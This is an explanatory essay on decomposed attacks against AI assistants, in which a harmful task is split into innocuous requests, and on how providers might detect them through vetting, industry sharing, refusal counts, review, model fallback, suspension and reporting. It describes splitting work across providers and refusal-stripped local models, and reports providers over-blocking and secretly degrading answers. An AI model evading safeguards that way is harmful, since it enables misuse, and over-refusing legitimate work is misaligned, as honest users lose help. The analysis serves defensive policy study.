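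Deciding which capabilities need approval is difficult. Companies use these programs for work that already looks dangerous, and Anthropic tells customers that they don't need approval for everyday secure development. But a decomposed attack consists of requests that look like everyday work, so to stop one, a company would have to require approval for an ordinary capability. Many more people would then have to apply or do without it.

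Approved users may also misuse their access or lose control of it. Since September 1, 2026, individual members of OpenAI's program have had to sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This makes approved accounts harder to steal, but a member can still pass answers to someone else. OpenAI acknowledges in *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* that its extra checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

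Vetting tends to favor established organizations. At Anthropic, independent researchers can apply for only one tier, Defense Access, while organizations that use the API or an enterprise plan can apply for all three. Anthropic has also required participants to let it retain their data, which some customers otherwise avoid for confidentiality. Errors are another problem. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reported losing approved access in July 2026 because of a subscription change and then being unable to pass verification again. The user wrote that support staff could not override the result. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a researcher in that position needs someone who can correct the mistake.

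### Other companies and open-weight models

Even if one company knew who its users were, an attacker could send some of the requests to another company. Pramod and colleagues note that people can route parts of a task to different tools and outside AI agents, so that none receives the wider context. Leo could ask one company's assistant for the outline and another's for the opening, using his own name both times. Each company would have a complete and accurate record of harmless requests, much like two banks that each receive part of a split deposit.

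He could also use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Only the user has a record of what such a model produces, and users can train it to stop refusing requests. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the attacker splits each task into parts using a local Qwen model with its refusals removed.

The researchers discarded every task that the local model could complete by itself, so an attacker using that model would still need the commercial service for the remaining 91. As open-weight models improve, attackers will need fewer answers from commercial services, and less of each attack will pass through those services. When an open-weight model can complete a task alone, a company cannot prevent misuse by checking its users' identities.

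Strict checks may also drive honest users to models that nobody monitors. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese news article *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, some ChatGPT users received requests for an ID and a live selfie video in June 2026, and one commenter then suggested switching to a local model immediately.

### What AI companies share

Companies could recover some of the missing context by telling one another about misuse. Six of them, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, share information through an industry nonprofit under a voluntary agreement signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what the agreement covers:

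- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its rules
- threats, including possible attackers and technical signs of their activity
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including detecting misuse. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

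Sharing information has already helped identify groups that use several companies' models. Anthropic confirmed some of its findings about the three laboratories with industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three American companies were using the Forum to detect further attempts to copy their models.

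The Forum's arrangement is still closer to the voluntary sharing between banks under section 314(b) than to a shared register like the pharmacies' NPLEx. The Forum describes no common record of users or requests, and no way for a company to check what a user has already obtained from its competitors. Sharing under section 314(b) usually begins when one bank becomes suspicious. If Leo asks three companies for one part each, none of them has a reason to contact the others.

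A true register would be much harder to build for AI requests than for cold medicine. AI companies would need a reliable way to recognize the same person at every company, and an agreed list of the parts that make up each dangerous task. The list would be sensitive because it would amount to a set of instructions. If the register covered all requests, it would record what hundreds of millions of people ask. If it covered only requests that match the list, most of the people in it would probably still be honest, but their entries would show that they had asked for part of something dangerous.

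The register would also have to include enough companies. The three laboratories that Anthropic accused all offer their own models, but none belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. That could help with companies that run their own services and are willing to cooperate, but a person who runs an open-weight model at home would not appear in anyone's records.

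## Refusing, limiting or reviewing once a pattern appears

A provider that knows one person made a series of requests still has to decide what to do about them. Companies hire Priya, a security consultant, to test their defenses. While working for four clients in one month, she asks an assistant how an outsider could map a company's network, how a newly published software flaw works, how to word a fake phishing email for staff training, how intruders move from one machine to another, and how they hide their traces. Together, the answers cover every stage of an attack.

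The provider could borrow any of three rules from regulators. It could refuse people who split a task on purpose, cap each user's total, or keep serving while someone reviews the record. The case for each rule relies on analogy, because regulators designed them for cash and pills.

### Refusing people who seek the whole

A rule modeled on the structuring ban would prohibit an assistant from supplying the parts of a task to someone seeking the whole if it would refuse the whole task. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) come close to this, warning that people who circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access. Splitting a refused task would presumably count as circumvention.

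The argument for the rule has four premises. The assistant must be right to refuse the whole. The parts must be nearly as harmful as the whole, which is doubtful if combining them takes a skill the user lacks. Withholding them must make the task harder, which it won't if they are in any textbook. And the assistant must be able to tell that the user is seeking the whole.

That last premise is the weakest. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who use an assistant for security work is an attacker. Every attacker asks for all five parts, but so do 60 percent of the others, because their work requires them. Someone who has asked for all five then has about a 1 in 600 chance of being an attacker. Now suppose half of the attackers, but only 1 in 1,000 of the others, also ask for help against a company that has not agreed to a test. For a user who has done both, the chance is about 45 percent. Requests for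 the parts are therefore weak evidence of purpose on their own, and the provider needs other evidence, such as an unwilling target, a stated aim, or an earlier request for the whole that the assistant refused.

Legitimate and dangerous work also overlap in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

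Under this rule, Priya gets her answers because nothing in her record suggests a harmful aim. But a client may hire her to carry out a complete test attack. If the assistant refuses to plan it and she then asks for the steps separately to get the whole attack, she would break a rule against evading refusals even though her purpose is lawful, much as people with lawful money can break the structuring ban. A rule against harmful purposes would allow her requests, but the provider would need some way to confirm that the client had agreed to the test.

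### Counting messages or refusals

A cap on messages or computing would restrict Priya more than an attacker. She might send 500 messages in a busy month, while an attacker who knows what to ask needs only five short answers. A limit on cold medicine works better because every extra tablet lets a laboratory make more of the drug. Usage caps make sense for the few kinds of misuse that also grow with volume, such as copying a model by collecting millions of its answers.

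Counting refused attempts is more promising. If each attempt to get around a safeguard has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 percent after five attempts and about 98 percent after 400. Making that many attempts is easy to automate. In one Anthropic test, a program attacked Anthropic's models over 400 turns, restarting or going back whenever a safeguard blocked it.

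Several existing policies depend on such counts. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of violations across the whole account. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*, OpenAI may warn ChatGPT users who seek child sexual abuse material and may permanently remove the accounts of those who persist. Counting is fairly safe in that case because few people have an innocent reason to keep asking for this material.

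In security work, however, a limit of five refusals a month would suspend Priya if the assistant wrongly refused 2 percent of her 500 messages, because she would collect ten. OpenAI and Anthropic also encourage users to try again. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users whose allowed requests are blocked to retry with a narrower scope, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that editing a message before retrying often helps. A provider that counted every retry as suspicious would penalize users for following its advice.

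Anthropic discourages repeated attempts more mildly, by charging for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. It does this to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", and only for requests about biology, copying models, and developing advanced language models, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. Priya would therefore pay for a blocked security request only if the block came partway through an answer.

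Counting refusals does little against a well-planned decomposed request, because the attacker chooses parts that the assistant will not refuse. It mainly catches people who are still finding out what the assistant will answer.

### Serving while someone reviews

A bank can file a SAR and keep the customer's account open, and a provider can likewise keep answering a user while a person examines the record. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts or conversations for possible violence, and trained staff then read them in context, including any pattern of behavior over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can detect warning signs but may miss what the user intends.

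Under this rule, a reviewer would probably find Priya's draft reports to her clients and advice on fixing each flaw, and would clear her without interrupting her work. The result would be less certain if she withheld her clients' names from the assistant for confidentiality, as a careful consultant might.

The drawback of answering requests during a review is that the provider can't take the answers back. If a review takes two days and the attacker needs only one more answer, the reviewer will learn about the attack too late to stop it. Answering during a review is safer when much of the harmful work remains to be done, or when the worst outcome is minor, such as an essay written for a pupil.

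Reviewers also need records of past requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all business customers' traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It then deletes the data in almost all cases. Deletion protects privacy, but if a business customer asks for one part every six weeks, the stored traffic never contains two parts at once.

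| Rule | What happens to Priya | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone seeking a harmful whole | She gets her answers | A request to attack a company that has not agreed to a test |
| Cap messages or computing | She runs out in a busy month | Nothing about her purpose, since the cap ignores it |
| Suspend after five refusals | She loses access because of false positives | Fewer wrong refusals, or a review before the suspension |
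| Serve while a person reviews | She keeps working and is probably cleared | A record with no sign of clients or defensive work |

### Choosing a response

Whichever rule reveals a pattern, the provider can respond to it in several ways.

| Response | When it takes effect | Can the provider undo it? | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Before the answer | Yes, by answering later | This request did not pass |
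| Less capable model | Before the answer | Yes | The request raised a flag, if there is a notice |
| Request for context | Before the answer | Yes | The provider wants to know the purpose |
| Confidential review | After some answers | Not the answers already given | Nothing |
| Suspension | Before any further answers | Access, but not lost time | The provider suspects the account |
| Report to authorities | When the authorities act | No | Possibly nothing until then |

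A refusal is fast and easy to reverse, but an attacker learns from it which request to reword. It may also leave less evidence of a crime, just as blocking medicine sales left the police with less evidence, although the provider can still record the attempt.

Passing the request to a less capable model is gentler on honest users. At its launch, Fable 5 handed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic admitted that the system would sometimes flag harmless requests but said it triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Some users are affected more than others. Anthropic now tells people doing security work to expect high fallback rates and advises against using Fable models for professional biology research.

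Priya would see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation would stay on the older model until she switched back. If she turns automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Switching is weak against decomposed requests because an attacker also gets the older model's answer, which may be good enough if the parts are ordinary. The method protects best when at least one part is too hard for the older model.

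According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic at first secretly degraded answers to requests for help with training advanced language models. After strong criticism, the company began visibly switching these requests to a different model, a reversal that *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) dates to within two days of the launch. Secrecy denies attackers information about which requests pass, but honest users can't allow for a weakness they don't know about. If Priya relied on a secretly degraded answer, she might tell a client that a vulnerable system was safe.

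OpenAI similarly rerouted suspicious traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected accounts could regain the newer model by joining the company's vetted access program, and OpenAI planned to switch in most cases from checking accounts to checking individual requests. That would be fairer to Priya, who would lose the better model for one question instead of for all her work. It would also make decomposed requests easier to get through, unless each check includes the earlier requests.

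Asking for context might reveal more. Priya could explain that a client had hired her and describe what the test allowed. An attacker could invent the same story, and the assistant usually couldn't check it. But asking would put the false explanation on record, where it would be useful evidence of purpose if someone reviewed the account later.

### Suspensions and police reports

A suspension stops everything a person does with the assistant, so a mistaken one does a lot of harm. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "cyber abuse", two days after the researcher published an analysis of the software in their own Samsung television. According to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report, the account held about $500 in credit. OpenAI restored it 11 days later and apologized. Others lost accounts in similar circumstances, and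 an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental", according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026).

A restriction can also affect the user's colleagues. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may restrict access when suspicious activity through its API passes certain thresholds. If a customer's software labels each end user with a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those labels, it may suspend the whole organization. If Priya's firm had not set them up, everyone there could lose access for up to seven days because of her month of work, unless support staff restored it sooner.

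A suspension is also easy for a determined person to evade. OpenAI told a Canadian minister that in June 2025, before the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, it had banned the attacker's account. Its staff had reviewed the account but had not found the credible and imminent planning that would have led them to contact the police. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reported that the attacker had a second account. OpenAI then promised to notify the police of credible threats even if a user had not named a target or a time.

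OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so we can't tell from the figure whether referrals are rising or how many were justified. Brinsa (2026) counted two referrals by Anthropic within six weeks in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* and criticized the lack of a published threshold.

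In one of OpenAI's referrals, the user had stated his purpose outright. A former Goldman Sachs analyst repeatedly described plans to kill an ex-girlfriend, including where he would wait for her. Reviewers passed the conversations to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). Priya's record contains no threat and no victim, so it would fall far short of OpenAI's standard of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

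### Notice and appeal

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for bans and appeals in the first half of 2026. The campaign group No AI Lockout has collected Anthropic's figures for the previous six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
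| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These figures do not measure misuse, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for coming from unsupported countries. They don't give the error rate either, because people who run thousands of fake accounts are unlikely to appeal every ban, and some honest users give up. But unless Anthropic reversed some correct bans out of leniency, it wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts whose owners appealed.

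Users need to know what to dispute before they can appeal effectively, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may" notify them with details and reasons. Anthropic gives banned users an appeal form and lets them export at least some of their data. Members of an organization that Anthropic has paused can also request a review.

The television researcher had public attention as well as an appeal. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter reported losing an account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for security jobs. The recruiter appealed and received a form reply that allowed no further appeals. OpenAI's side is missing, but a false positive is plausible because such résumés describe attacks in detail.

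### Should the response depend on severity?

The case for adjusting the response to the possible harm is a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that a request belongs to an attack, H the harm a refusal would prevent, and C the cost of refusing an honest person. Refusing is worthwhile when p is greater than C/(C + H). If C is $100 and H is $10,000, the provider should refuse when the chance is above about 1 percent. If H is $100 million, the threshold falls to about one in a million, which is so low that the provider hardly needs to know the user's purpose.

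Anthropic reasoned this way about biological weapons. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. At one point even "What is protein?" triggered a fallback to the older model. In August it retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in testing, and said the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research. A more precise classifier could therefore have spared honest users most of those fallbacks. Anthropic says waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That is a reasonable defense of a temporary measure, especially since users still got an answer from the older model.

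But H is a guess, and a large enough guess can justify blocking an entire subject. H should also include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If nine in ten attackers would get the same answer from another model, H is a tenth as large.

The calculation also supports suspensions and police reports much less strongly. Once the provider has withheld the dangerous answer, suspending the user prevents only later attempts, and an honest user loses an account rather than an answer. A severe possible harm can therefore justify refusing Priya on very weak evidence, but punishing her should require good evidence about Priya herself. Reporting a user to the police to prevent an imminent killing can be justified without proof, but it still requires more evidence than a list of topics.

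People who object to surveillance may still dislike the records that pattern detection requires. Anthropic does not train on the data it keeps for 30 days, and it logs every time a person looks at that data. These measures limit the intrusion without removing it. OpenAI lets some organizations use its API without retaining their data, but it applies extra blocks to their individual requests. Those customers gain privacy but may lose answers that a reviewer with more context would have allowed.

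The worry about chilled inquiry is that people will stop asking legitimate questions. OpenAI announced limits in October 2026 under which ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's reason for asking (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Historians will lose some useful answers as a result. People with violent thoughts may also hide them from an assistant that could have directed them to help. The evidence for these effects is mostly anecdotal, but some researchers who study their own devices are already moving to open-weight models that they run on their own computers.

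The objection to unexplained penalties is the strongest of the three, because providers could meet much of it with little downside. Banks must keep SARs confidential to avoid warning suspects, but a suspended user already knows that something is wrong. According to an OpenAI help page, some older versions of its products displayed the message "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". A message like that doesn't reveal which requests raised the flags or how many flags it takes to lose access. Priya would still learn from it that the problem was her security work as a whole, so she could send the provider her contracts instead of guessing which question had caused the problem.
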